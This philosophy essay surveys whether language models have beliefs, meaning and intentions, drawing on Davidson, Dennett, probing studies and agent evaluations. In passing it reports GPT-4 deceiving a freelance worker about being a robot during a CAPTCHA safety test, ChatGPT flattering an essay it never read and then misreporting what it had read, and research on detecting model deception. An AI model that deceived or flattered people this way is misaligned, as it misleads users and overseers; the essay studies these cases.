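Semantic minimalists can say that a chatbot's "Ana is ready" expresses a complete proposition, but they can say the same of those words in a book. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly object to Grindrod's use of Ruth Millikan's theory. They argue that even if the theory is true and applies to language models, it doesn't establish whether a model relates words to the world intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model. Grindrod could agree, having argued that producing a meaningful word takes less than having a meaningful thought.

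Minimalism also has a difficulty with the content of the supposed belief. Suppose the chatbot that marked Ana's practice papers can also make bookings. It outputs "Ana is ready" and enters her for the exam. If it believes that she is ready for the exam, and its instructions are to enter students who are, the belief helps explain the booking. But the minimal proposition is just that Ana is ready, without specifying what for, so believing it would give the chatbot no more reason to enter her for the exam than to book her a taxi.

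Treating minimal propositions as what people believe can also make sensible people look irrational. On the afternoon when Ana has revised thoroughly but can't find her boots, Nina might tell a colleague on the phone, "Ana is ready," and then tell the group at the door, "Ana isn't ready." If Nina believed the minimal proposition each sentence expresses, she would believe a proposition *r* and its negation, ¬*r*. But Nina hasn't contradicted herself, because she believes that Ana is ready for the exam and that Ana isn't ready to go out in the rain.

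Minimalists can best reply that their theory was never meant to supply the contents of thoughts. Borg wanted to explain what a hearer can work out from the words alone, and people can think more than their words encode. Cappelen and Lepore can add that in the first conversation Nina also says that Ana is ready for the exam, and this can be what she believes. Perhaps a few beliefs have minimal content. A receptionist who takes the message "Ana is ready" without knowing what Ana is ready for may believe it because she trusts the caller. But that belief would explain little of what she does beyond passing the message on.

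The reply is a good defence of minimalism as a theory of language. It also means that we can't use minimalism to work out what a chatbot believes, even if we already know that it believes something. We would need other evidence, such as the booking, to find out whether the belief concerns the exam. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is less of a problem, because its content is specific enough to explain why someone books a train to Madrid. But that belief can explain a chatbot's booking only if the chatbot has it.

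### Belief and meaning together

Contextualists who rely on speakers' intentions avoid the problem of thin content. On their view, a speaker who says "Ana is ready" can be saying that Ana is ready for the exam, because that is what the speaker intends to convey. But if the intentions have to be the chatbot's own, the chatbot must also have beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker to have beliefs about what her words mean and how others will interpret them. We would therefore have to attribute beliefs to the chatbot to establish what it said, so we couldn't use what it said as independent evidence that it has beliefs.

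The intention presupposes that the speaker has some beliefs, but not that she believes what she says, so relying on it isn't quite the same as assuming the conclusion. Someone who lies that Ana is ready for the exam must have beliefs about the word "ready" and about her audience, without believing that Ana is ready. Presupposing some beliefs is harmless if we already know that the speaker has them and want to find out which, as we usually do with people, but with a chatbot the question is often whether it has any beliefs at all.

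Donald Davidson held that belief and meaning depend on each other for every speaker. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for the boats others call ketches. You can't tell which from his remark alone. If you knew what he meant by the word, you could work out what he believed about the boat, and vice versa.

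Davidson's solution was to work out meanings and beliefs together. An interpreter starts with which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances, and assumes that the speaker is right about most things. She then looks for the combination of the two that best fits everything the speaker says and does. A single remark is like the equation *x* + *y* = 5, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. Remarks in other circumstances add equations and rule out more of the possible answers. If your friend sees the next three ketches in good light and still calls them yawls, he probably just uses the word differently.

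This interdependence is not viciously circular, but Davidson's method has to start from the sentences a speaker holds true, and he acknowledged that holding a sentence true is already an attitude. An interpreter can often recognise this attitude in people without knowing what their sentences mean, because she can assume that they hold many of the sentences they utter true. But a chatbot may output a sentence because it is playing a character or continuing a story, or because its training favoured flattery, so we need evidence that it holds any sentences true.

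The interpreter also has to see what the speaker is talking about. In Alan Turing's test, a judge questions a hidden machine by typing. Davidson argued in an essay on the test that typed answers alone couldn't show whether the machine meant anything, because the judge couldn't observe how its words were connected with the world. This is less of an obstacle with chatbots that accept photographs. Researchers can show a chatbot photographs of several boats and see which ones it calls yawls, but they still have to decide whether it takes its descriptions to be true.

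Attributions of belief and intention can support each other when the evidence is a whole pattern of behaviour. The reasoning is viciously circular only if someone uses a single output to show that a chatbot has beliefs, and then uses those beliefs to show what the output says. A contextualist who thinks that public facts, such as the topic of the conversation, determine what is said avoids this circularity. But on that view, as on minimalism, the sentence could have its content whether or not the chatbot believed anything.

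### Whose belief a borrowed intention expresses

Another way to avoid the circle is to rely on somebody else's intentions. Suppose Ana's tutor asks a chatbot to write to her parents that she is ready for the exam, then reads the draft and sends it. The tutor's intention makes clear what "ready" means in the letter, and the tutor plainly has beliefs. Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that on a strict version of Grice's view, the chatbot in such a case is an instrument of a human speaker and not a speaker itself.

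The letter's sincerity depends on what the tutor believes. If she thinks that Ana will fail but sends the letter to keep the parents happy, she is lying. If she changes her mind about Ana overnight, she can send the same draft honestly in the morning, even though nothing about the chatbot has changed. Her intention gives the words their speaker meaning, and any belief they express is hers.

The same is true of developers. If they intend the output to mean whatever it means in English, their intention at most gives it that meaning. They have no view about Ana, so when a chatbot outputs "Ana is ready" unprompted, the sentence doesn't express a belief of theirs.

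Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies for people leaves gaps in responsibility for what chatbots say. On Löhr's view, responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. But even if there were good reasons to hold a chatbot responsible for a false statement, they wouldn't show that it believed the statement. Companies are often liable for errors that no one in the company believed.

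### The case for going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the idea that we need a theory of intentions before we can attribute beliefs. They start from what they regard as a simple observation. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They then connect this observation with mental states through a series of links, including these:

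- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers a question performs an action.
- Anything that performs actions has intentions.

Intentions are thus a conclusion of the argument rather than a premise. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of knowledge and belief, without claiming that knowledge or belief consists in it. In the same way, finding Jones over a corpse with a knife in his hand is strong evidence that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent isn't a reason to doubt that evidence. They give the same reply to thought experiments about machines that behave as we do but have no minds.

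In one thought experiment, someone called Adam agrees that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. We usually treat correct answers as a sign of knowledge. Teachers set tests for this reason, and if a friend can tell us who directed a French film, we go back to them with our next question about films. If Adam accepts this evidence for people but not for Claude, he needs a reason for treating Claude differently. He also has to explain how Claude keeps getting the answers right if it doesn't know them.

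Cappelen and Dever answer the objection that chatbots make things up by pointing out that children do too. Children also give irrelevant answers, and they may burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, but nobody concludes from this that children have no minds.

Cappelen and Dever also claim that people are very good at telling which things have minds, and if pressed would put our reliability at well over 99 per cent. They don't think the early chatbot ELIZA is a serious counterexample, because the illusion that it had a mind didn't last. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA responded "this is ridiculous" after four sentences. People have talked to current chatbots for far longer without losing the impression of a mind. Freire and colleagues answer that even a consistent conversation doesn't show that users are right to attribute a mind,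 and that better performance might instead strengthen the illusion.

Cappelen and Dever also offer what they call a toy model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs. Roughly, ChatGPT believes something because training has disposed it to say so. This account doesn't require an earlier belief for the sentence to express. These dispositions could even be ChatGPT's evidence, as a feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical is evidence for us. English speakers can tell that "Uranium slither quickly and under proper sufficiency or" is ungrammatical before they can explain why, because long exposure to the language has trained them. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's disposition to say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia may likewise be its way of seeing what the world is like.

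### Can a belief have borrowed content?

A critic might say that ChatGPT's states have only derived intentionality and so can't be beliefs. Borg concluded in 2025 that language models' outputs are meaningful, but that describing the models as thinking may make no sense if thinking involves original intentionality.

Cappelen and Dever reply that many human beliefs have derived content too. Alex, for example, believes that quarks come in three colours, and she could form this belief only because she learned the word "quark" from people who already used it. Even her perceptual beliefs have their content partly because natural selection shaped her senses. If content that comes from outside doesn't prevent Alex from having beliefs, it doesn't prevent ChatGPT from having them either. If someone insists that Alex's belief has original intentionality despite its history, Cappelen and Dever think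 the same can be said of ChatGPT.

This reply is a good answer to the view that a belief can't get its content from other people's words. But it uses "derived" in a broader sense than philosophers do when they discuss road signs. Alex learned her word from others, but her belief, unlike a sign, doesn't depend on anyone else using or interpreting it. It guides what she infers about quarks even if nobody knows she has it. A printed copy of "Quarks come in three colours" also gets its content from English, but the page has no beliefs. The reply answers one objection to attributing beliefs to models, but the evidence that they have any must still come from what they do.

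### What a correct answer is worth

The claim that chatbots answer questions is ambiguous. In a thin sense, anything that displays the right words in response to a question answers it, as a railway enquiry machine does. In a richer sense, to answer is to tell somebody something, which is an illocutionary act. Cappelen and Dever's observation that chatbots answer questions is hard to deny in the thin sense, but answering in that sense does not obviously require knowledge. Answering in the richer sense plausibly does, but a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed chatbots doing it.

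Cappelen and Dever believe that the parts of their picture support one another. The case for saying that a system tells us things is stronger if it has beliefs, and the case for saying that it has beliefs is stronger if it acts. This mutual support resembles the interdependence Davidson describes, and it isn't a fallacy. But claims that support one another give us little reason to accept them unless there is independent evidence for at least one, so the argument depends heavily on how strongly a correct answer supports attributing belief.

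*Deflating Deflationism*, a critical study of arguments against mental states in language models, describes a type of objection that bears on this. Etiological debunking arguments, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls them, appeal to how a model was trained, or to how it generates its outputs, to undercut its behaviour as evidence of a mental capacity. Probability theory shows how this could work. Let *B* be the hypothesis that a system believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and *E* the observation that it gives this answer. Bayes's theorem implies that:

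P(*B* | *E*) / P(¬*B* | *E*) = [P(*B*) / P(¬*B*)] × [P(*E* | *B*) / P(*E* | ¬*B*)]

The last fraction measures how strongly the answer supports the belief. Suppose that a student who believes it would give the answer 95 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't would give it 1 per cent of the time. The answer then multiplies the odds of belief by 95. A language model, however, has been trained to predict text that contains the answer many times. Even with no beliefs at all, it might give the answer, say, 90 per cent of the time. If it would do so 95 per cent of the time with the belief, the answer multiplies the odds by less than 1.06. These figures are invented, but they show why Adam isn't just making an exception for Claude. He doesn't have to regard Claude's success as a fluke either, because the training explains it.

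The same reasoning casts doubt on the figure of 99 per cent. That record comes mostly from judgements about other people, animals and household objects, none of which had been trained to reproduce human conversation. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever acknowledge a related worry that if we recognise minds only by recognising people, we shouldn't expect to be reliable about minds in other forms. They reply that we don't seem to rely on outward form, since we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But many of those creatures talk, and training makes language models talk fluently too.

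A model's training history makes belief unnecessary to explain one well-known answer, but it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* distinguishes arguments that a mental capacity isn't needed to explain what a system does from arguments that the system's history rules the capacity out. The argument from training is of the first kind. A child may name Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia because a teacher drilled her in capital cities, and the drill may have worked by giving her that belief.

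Cappelen and Dever can also appeal to questions whose answers a model is less likely to have seen. They ask how many outcomes a race between four people can have if exactly two of them tie. There are six ways to choose the pair and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, which makes 36. Claude can give this answer and explain each step. If the question isn't in the training text, a system that had only memorised answers would be much less likely to get it right, so success is better evidence of some state that guides reasoning.

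The toy model of belief formation also sets too low a bar for belief. When Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to an essay, it called the essay "a stunning piece". Stone and Stojnić point out that words like "stunning" normally express the speaker's own judgement and require some acquaintance with the work, but ChatGPT hadn't retrieved the essay. ChatGPT was clearly disposed to produce the sentence. If that disposition were enough for belief, ChatGPT believed that an essay it had never processed was stunning, and there would be little difference between sincere praise and flattery. To distinguish them, Cappelen and Dever would have to require that the disposition persist when flattery brings no reward, or that it fit with other things the language model does.

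A model's output may also be better evidence of belief on some subjects than on others. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) grants for the sake of argument that a chatbot might have ordinary beliefs about the world, but doubts that it could have the beliefs about itself that a real apology requires. On this view, it says "I" only because its training text contains first-person language. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it owed her "a full, honest response", and then gave another false account of what it had read. Someone could reasonably treat its answers about Mongolia as a better guide to its beliefs than its remarks about its own conduct.

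### Does a model say anything at all?

Leighton thinks people often reach opposite conclusions about chatbots because they use different theories of meaning. If a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", a follower of Grice will look for a communicative intention, find none, and deny that the model said anything. Other philosophers look for causal connections with the world or for functions like those that evolution produces. A pragmatist looks at how people use the sentence, such as when they rely on it to plan a trip, infer from it that Paris is in France, or challenge it if it seems wrong.

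Leighton suggests starting with this shared practice and adding further requirements only for purposes that need them. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining", without meaning to tell anyone, a strict follower of Grice would say the note means nothing, yet a passer-by can read it and take an umbrella. To explain how people use chatbots to find things out, Leighton thinks we can say that models take part in linguistic practice. They respond to its norms, for example by producing a correction when a user objects. But they don't *own* those norms, because they don't treat what they say as commitments that others can hold them to.

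Leighton's account of the word "say" is sensible, since a lawyer deciding who made a promise may need a stricter sense of the word than a traveller looking for a station. But the account is not an argument that models have beliefs. Leighton assumes that they form none and says most parties to the debate agree, although Cappelen and Dever reject that assumption outright.

Belief also probably doesn't depend on the choice of framework in the same way. We can decide, depending on our purpose, whether to count "Ana is ready" as something the chatbot said. Our decision doesn't affect whether the chatbot then enters her for the exam, or whether it would cancel the entry if her next practice paper were poor.

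## Can a model have beliefs whatever anyone intends?

Suppose the chatbot enters Ana for the exam after a good practice paper and cancels the entry after a poor one. Interpretationists think that enough coherent behaviour of this kind is all that belief requires. On their view, it doesn't matter what the developers intended or what Ana's tutor meant by her prompt.

Daniel Dennett, who developed the best-known version of the view, described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we rely on what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it should, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Anyone who supposes that the chatbot wants to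 enter only students who are ready, and that it now believes Ana isn't, can predict the cancellation at once. Nobody could predict it from the currents in the chatbot's chips, and no engineer wrote a rule about Ana.

One could also say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states. Dennett's answer, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains it, is that a system has beliefs only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat fails this test because "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" already explains everything it does. Some interpretationists add further conditions, which they could use to exclude, for example, a machine that looks up each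 reply in a gigantic table.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who takes interpretationism seriously should count a model's use of newly invented names as evidence that it has beliefs. They don't claim to know that interpretationism is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives interpretationism a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that the names raise the probability of beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8 if interpretationism is true, and make no difference on any rival theory. The reader's overall probability of beliefs then goes up by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. For someone who gives interpretationism a probability of only 0.05, it goes up by 0.015. So the argument will barely change the mind of a reader who has other reasons to reject interpretationism.

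### Interpretable, even if nobody interprets it

"A system has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them" could mean two things:

- The system has a belief because someone interprets it that way.
- The system has a belief because such an interpretation *would* succeed, in the sense that it would explain and predict what the system does.

On the first reading, belief depends on other people's attitudes, so a chatbot loses its beliefs when nobody is paying attention to it. Interpretationists mean the second. A river is navigable if a boat could travel along it, even if no boat ever has. Similarly, suppose an agent repairs a program while its user sleeps, and the best explanation of what it did at three o'clock is that it believed a certain file was corrupt. Then it already had that belief at three o'clock, before the user read the log at breakfast.

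*AI Wellbeing* adds a distinction from the philosopher William Child. Constitutive interpretationists hold that having beliefs consists in being interpretable as having them, while non-constitutive interpretationists hold only that the two always go together. Neither view requires an actual interpreter. People are still involved indirectly, since what counts as a good explanation may depend on what they find useful. But that is also true of explanations of Ana's behaviour, and nobody infers from it that her beliefs depend on our intentions.

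Many philosophers think that belief requires more than this. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces a term we can use while the question remains open. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p. This is word for word the interpretationist's definition of belief, but Chalmers uses it to define a new term rather than as a theory of belief. For example, an engineer may need to know whether a coding agent takes itself to be writing for Linux or for Windows, because the code will differ. She can say that it quasi-believes it is writing for Linux without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

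By definition, then, a quasi-belief doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The term is easy to misuse, though, because saying that a model has "only a quasi-belief" denies that it has a real belief, and that needs an argument. Saying that it has "at least a quasi-belief" leaves the question open.

### Looking inside

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes p only if, besides behaving interpretably, it has an internal state that represents p and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein review the main theories of what makes a state a representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share a structure with what it represents,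 or result from a process of selection.

Researchers usually look for information with a probe. In Othello-GPT, the network trained on records of Othello games, probes given only the network's activity misjudged the contents of a square 1.7 per cent of the time. But a probe could succeed even if the network had no representation of the board. The position follows from the moves played so far, so a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the network's activity, learn the rules during its own training, and work out the position itself.

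This worry also affects work with language models. In one experiment, a model had to steer an agent through a grid with walls to a goal, and researchers trained probes to tell from the model's activity what was in each cell. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted signals, was right about 39 per cent of the time, and a probe with two layers about 70 per cent. The model may encode the grid in a complicated way that only the stronger probe can read, but the stronger probe can also work out more of the answer itself. Neither result shows that the model uses a map of the grid to steer the agent.

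Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing that state. In a simple example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" after "I ate these". Researchers could edit the activity that encodes "these" as plural so that it encodes a singular. If "apple" then became more probable, the model was relying on that state. In Othello-GPT, such edits changed the predicted moves as expected, so the probes had found something the network uses.

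Other evidence suggests that models capture how directions and places relate to one another. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples of how to describe where the 1 was. After seeing examples about north and east, it could correctly answer questions about south and west, and it could also handle rotated grids. Other researchers found that cities and landmarks are arranged in Llama 2's internal activity in a way that closely matches real geography.

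Such findings support the claim that models represent the world, but they don't show belief, because a novelist also represents a city accurately while imagining events that never happened there. Showing belief would also require some sign that the model takes a representation to be *true*. True and false statements do tend to produce different patterns of activity, as Iwan Williams, who co-wrote *Chatting with Bots*, explains in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Researchers can make a model respond as if Paris weren't the capital of France by pushing the activity towards the "false" region.

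A probe that seems to detect truth may really detect something that often accompanies it, such as how often people write a sentence. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed four standards in 2024. Accuracy requires the model to mostly mark truths as true on subjects it has had a good chance to learn about. Coherence requires the marks to fit together. If the model gives "Madrid is the capital of Spain" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1. Uniformity requires the same kind of mark across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works for chemistry. Finally, use requires the marks to influence what the model outputs.

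A probe that detects how common a sentence is might meet the accuracy standard, because people write more truths than falsehoods about capital cities. It would probably fail the coherence standard, because "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is much more common than "Barcelona is not the capital of Spain", though both are true. None of the four standards includes a condition about what anyone intended. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein concluded it was still unclear whether any model met them.

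### From representing to acting

To be a belief, a state that a model treats as true must also guide what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who treats belief and desire as a pair. On his account, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if p, together with your other beliefs, were true. Without desires, a belief would have no action to guide. Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for internal representations is strong, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act.

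Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason to deny beliefs and desires to an imagined human being whose whole life consists of reading and typing. They offer this example in reply to people who doubt that a system that only produces text can act. Some models also do more than produce text. Google's PaLM-E, which joins a language model to a robot arm, could pick out a bag of crisps from among other objects when asked.

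Murray Shanahan's ladder of systems, from the bare model through chatbots to robots, suits this question better than a yes-or-no answer. When he writes that language models "do not literally have beliefs", he means roughly that the word isn't always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He isn't offering a theory of what belief really is. A coding agent that runs a test and rewrites the function when the test fails comes close to the kind of checking he connects with belief, although it acts only within the computer.

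Agents of this kind have improved quickly. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates that in March 2025 models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, its estimate had risen to tasks that take many hours.

A system probably could not complete such a task without keeping track of what it has already tried, which parts work and what remains to be done. If a test fails late in the work, the agent has to trace the failure to something it wrote much earlier. Completing the task is therefore good evidence of states that guide action over many steps, and far better evidence than a correct answer about Spain. It doesn't establish the stability that Goldstein and Levinstein ask about, because the tests measure whether the agent finishes, and an agent could finish while treating the same fact differently in two conversations.

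Goldstein and Levinstein have three other reservations about agents:

- The user sets the goal, so the agent's "desire" may be no more than a reflection of the instructions.
- Each session starts from a blank slate, so no lasting body of beliefs builds up.
- The model's training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests may pull in different directions, with nothing that clearly ranks them.

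The fact that someone else sets an agent's goals shouldn't count for much against its having beliefs. An accountant who is told to find an error in the books has a goal that someone else set, and she needs beliefs about the books to reach it. An agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can still have beliefs, though they may not last beyond the session, and some agents can now save notes for later sessions. The conflict between sources of instruction is a more serious problem. If it makes an agent's behaviour inconsistent, no single set of beliefs and desires will explain that behaviour well, and by the interpretationist's own standard the agent has fewer beliefs than it seems to.

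### When the wording changes the answer

Chatbots sometimes give different answers to equivalent questions. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. Her tutor should start to wonder whether she has memorised the answers. A model with a certain capacity should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. It fails at some, so the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

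But a failure can have other causes. Models used to be bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because the software splits the word into tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. We learn little from this failure about whether the model can count. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah. We don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

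These replies work only when independent evidence supports the excuse, as it does with tokens. Otherwise, someone could claim that a random sentence generator has beliefs by making up a new excuse for each inconsistency.

We should also want a model's beliefs to be somewhat sensitive to the prompt. Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. What a user types can change the activity that a model's weights produce, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is enough, even though the weights themselves don't change during a conversation. Philosophers call a belief *dispositional* when it is stored and *occurrent* when it is active. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network would encode dispositional beliefs in its weights and occurrent ones in its activity.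 A chatbot could therefore revise an occurrent belief within a conversation without changing the dispositional one. People rarely do this, though suspending disbelief during a film is fairly similar.

When a chatbot changes its answer, whether that counts for or against belief depends on what in the prompt caused the change. It counts in favour if the cause was a new map the user supplied, and against if the cause was the user writing "isn't it" at the end.

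Researchers who study deception face the same question. They often give a model a prompt that leads it to contradict what it outputs elsewhere, and count this as a lie. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that prompts can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so that the supposed lie is better understood as an honest answer.

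Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the claim that a model has beliefs even though its answers vary. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or a single agent with a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may believe the same thing throughout and output whatever suits the occasion. Whatever marks a sentence as true inside the network should vary with the answers in the first case and stay the same in the second.

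*Deflating Deflationism* concludes that our habit of attributing minds to chatbots gives us some reason to credit them with mental states that require little of a system, such as beliefs and desires, unless particular evidence defeats it. The habit gives us much less reason to credit them with conscious experience. This position seems fair for agents that behave consistently across many tasks, but it is harder to accept for an isolated answer, which we would expect from the training anyway.

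### Which of them believes it?

If each conversation produces its own agent, it isn't obvious what that agent is. A base model can continue an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat. To do so well, it has to infer what such a writer would believe. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models infer properties of the person likely to have written the text so far, including beliefs and goals, and that these shape what comes next. But the belief that the Earth is flat belongs to the imagined writer. The model represents that belief without holding it, as a biographer does with a subject's beliefs.

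A chatbot's helpful assistant may be another such character. This creates a practical difficulty for Smith and colleagues. It is easy to get a model to deceive by putting it in a story that calls for deception, but they think it unclear whether the model then intends to mislead anyone or is only playing its part.

An actor who plays a liar has beliefs of her own, which we can learn by talking to her after the show. A chatbot may have no such person behind the character. Developers have trained the assistant character so thoroughly that it appears in nearly every conversation, and the underlying network will play other characters just as readily. If the assistant relies on "Madrid is the capital of Spain" whenever it answers questions, plans journeys and writes code, that state does everything a belief would do, and pointing out that the assistant is a role does little to show that the state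 isn't a belief.

Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity, tied to the thread of memory that a conversation builds up, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that no single machine holds all the information about a conversation, which makes the hardware a poor candidate. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks we can talk about an AI companion as we talk about Frodo Baggins, but that no persisting entity corresponds to either.

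The comparison with Frodo fits belief less well than it fits consciousness, which is Birch's main concern. Unlike Frodo, a chatbot's character can answer questions and change its plans because of what a user tells it, and attributing beliefs to it helps to predict what it will do next. For an interpretationist, that makes the character a reasonable candidate for having the beliefs, although they may last no longer than the conversation. Representationalists have more trouble attributing beliefs to the character, because the states that carry the information belong to the network, which all the characters share. They could say instead that the network believes whatever it marks as true regardless of the role it is playing, which would include that Madrid is the capital of Spain but not that the Earth is flat.

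### Intentions of the model's own

If a model can have beliefs regardless of what anyone intends, it might also have intentions. This would matter to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that chatbots' output is meaningless, which depends on their claim that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intention.

Iwan Williams, in *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*, approaches the question by way of five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions:

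- They direct behaviour. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there should get someone to change what is in it.
- They can concern the next second or a retirement decades away.
- They can be as precise as a dancer's next movement or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
- They involve commitment. Someone may want both to eat the cake and to lose weight, but once she intends to eat it, she has settled the matter and won't reopen it without a reason.
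- They feed into further planning. If you intend to go on holiday in July, you have to buy tickets, and you can't also intend to work all month.

Williams compares two kinds of state inside language models with this list. The states resemble intentions in many respects, some of them surprising, but differ from human intentions in important ways.

One kind is the function vector. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model will continue with "down" because it has picked up from the examples that it should give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few components of the network carry a compact representation of the task. When researchers insert this vector while the model is processing quite different text, the model carries out the task there too. The vector therefore directs behaviour, and it is fairly abstract, since it applies to many words. But it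 is less like a general plan than a person's intention to give opposites, which can stay the same whether a question is open-ended or multiple-choice. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for the same concept in these two formats and found them nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated).

Verse provides better evidence that models look ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a word well before reaching it, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the end of a line, for example to one in "-ight", by adding a vector at the end of the previous line, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They found this in models with as few as a billion weights. So the model adapts its means to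 an end, though only one line ahead. One could test for commitment by disturbing the middle of the line and seeing whether the model uses different words to reach the same rhyme.

Behaviour can provide evidence too. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a test from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is already guaranteed. Suppose a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. If he adds that an ambulance is on the way, and GPT-4 then gives him other advice, this suggests that it aimed to get an ambulance called. If it repeats the instruction, it is more like the dog that Smith and colleagues describe, which has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden and keeps whining when its owner plainly isn't fooled.

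None of this yet amounts to a *communicative* intention, which concerns somebody else's mind. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a case that comes closer. During safety tests, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, and the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, the model produced "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then it misled him. Millière and Buckner point out that the episode served a goal that people had set. Still, nobody had told the model to deceive the worker, so that more specific aim arose along the way. The model's written reasoning doesn't prove that this aim caused its reply. To test that, one would want to alter the corresponding state inside the network and see whether the lie disappeared.

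A contextualist would need only what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention, which is a state with the right content that causes the words. Suppose researchers found a state that represents the exam and was active when the chatbot produced "ready" in "Ana is ready", and that when they replaced it with one that represents the rain, the chatbot went on to mention Ana's umbrella instead of her revision. That would be a good reason to say that the chatbot meant ready for the exam, even if neither the developers nor the user meant that.

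A strict follower of Grice would also require the chatbot to intend that the reader recognise what it is trying to convey. Andreas thinks models represent writers' communicative intentions, and that these representations influence the text as a writer's own intentions would. Whether that makes them the *model's* intentions is the question about role play again. Such an intention also requires beliefs about words and readers. This was a problem when the sentence itself was the only evidence for those beliefs, but probes and bookings could provide separate evidence.

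### Does the interpreter assume that the words are English?

Almost everyone who tests a chatbot's beliefs reads its output as English, as Smolin and Wilder did. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that this output has no meaning of its own, one might worry that it isn't evidence of belief.

In principle, an interpreter can start without knowing what the words mean. Chalmers connects work on the insides of AI systems with a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. From these facts, we have to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Davidson's version is harder, because the interpreter has to work out the same things from Karl's behaviour alone.

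This is easier with a system that can act as well as produce text. When an agent issues a command to delete a file, the computer deletes it whatever anyone takes the command to mean. When the chatbot enters Ana for the exam, her name appears on the list. Suppose it has handled 200 students, entering those with good practice papers and holding back the rest. Without reading its messages, we could attribute beliefs to it about who is likely to pass. If it also produced "ready" for nearly all the students it entered and hardly any of the others, we could use those beliefs to interpret the word.

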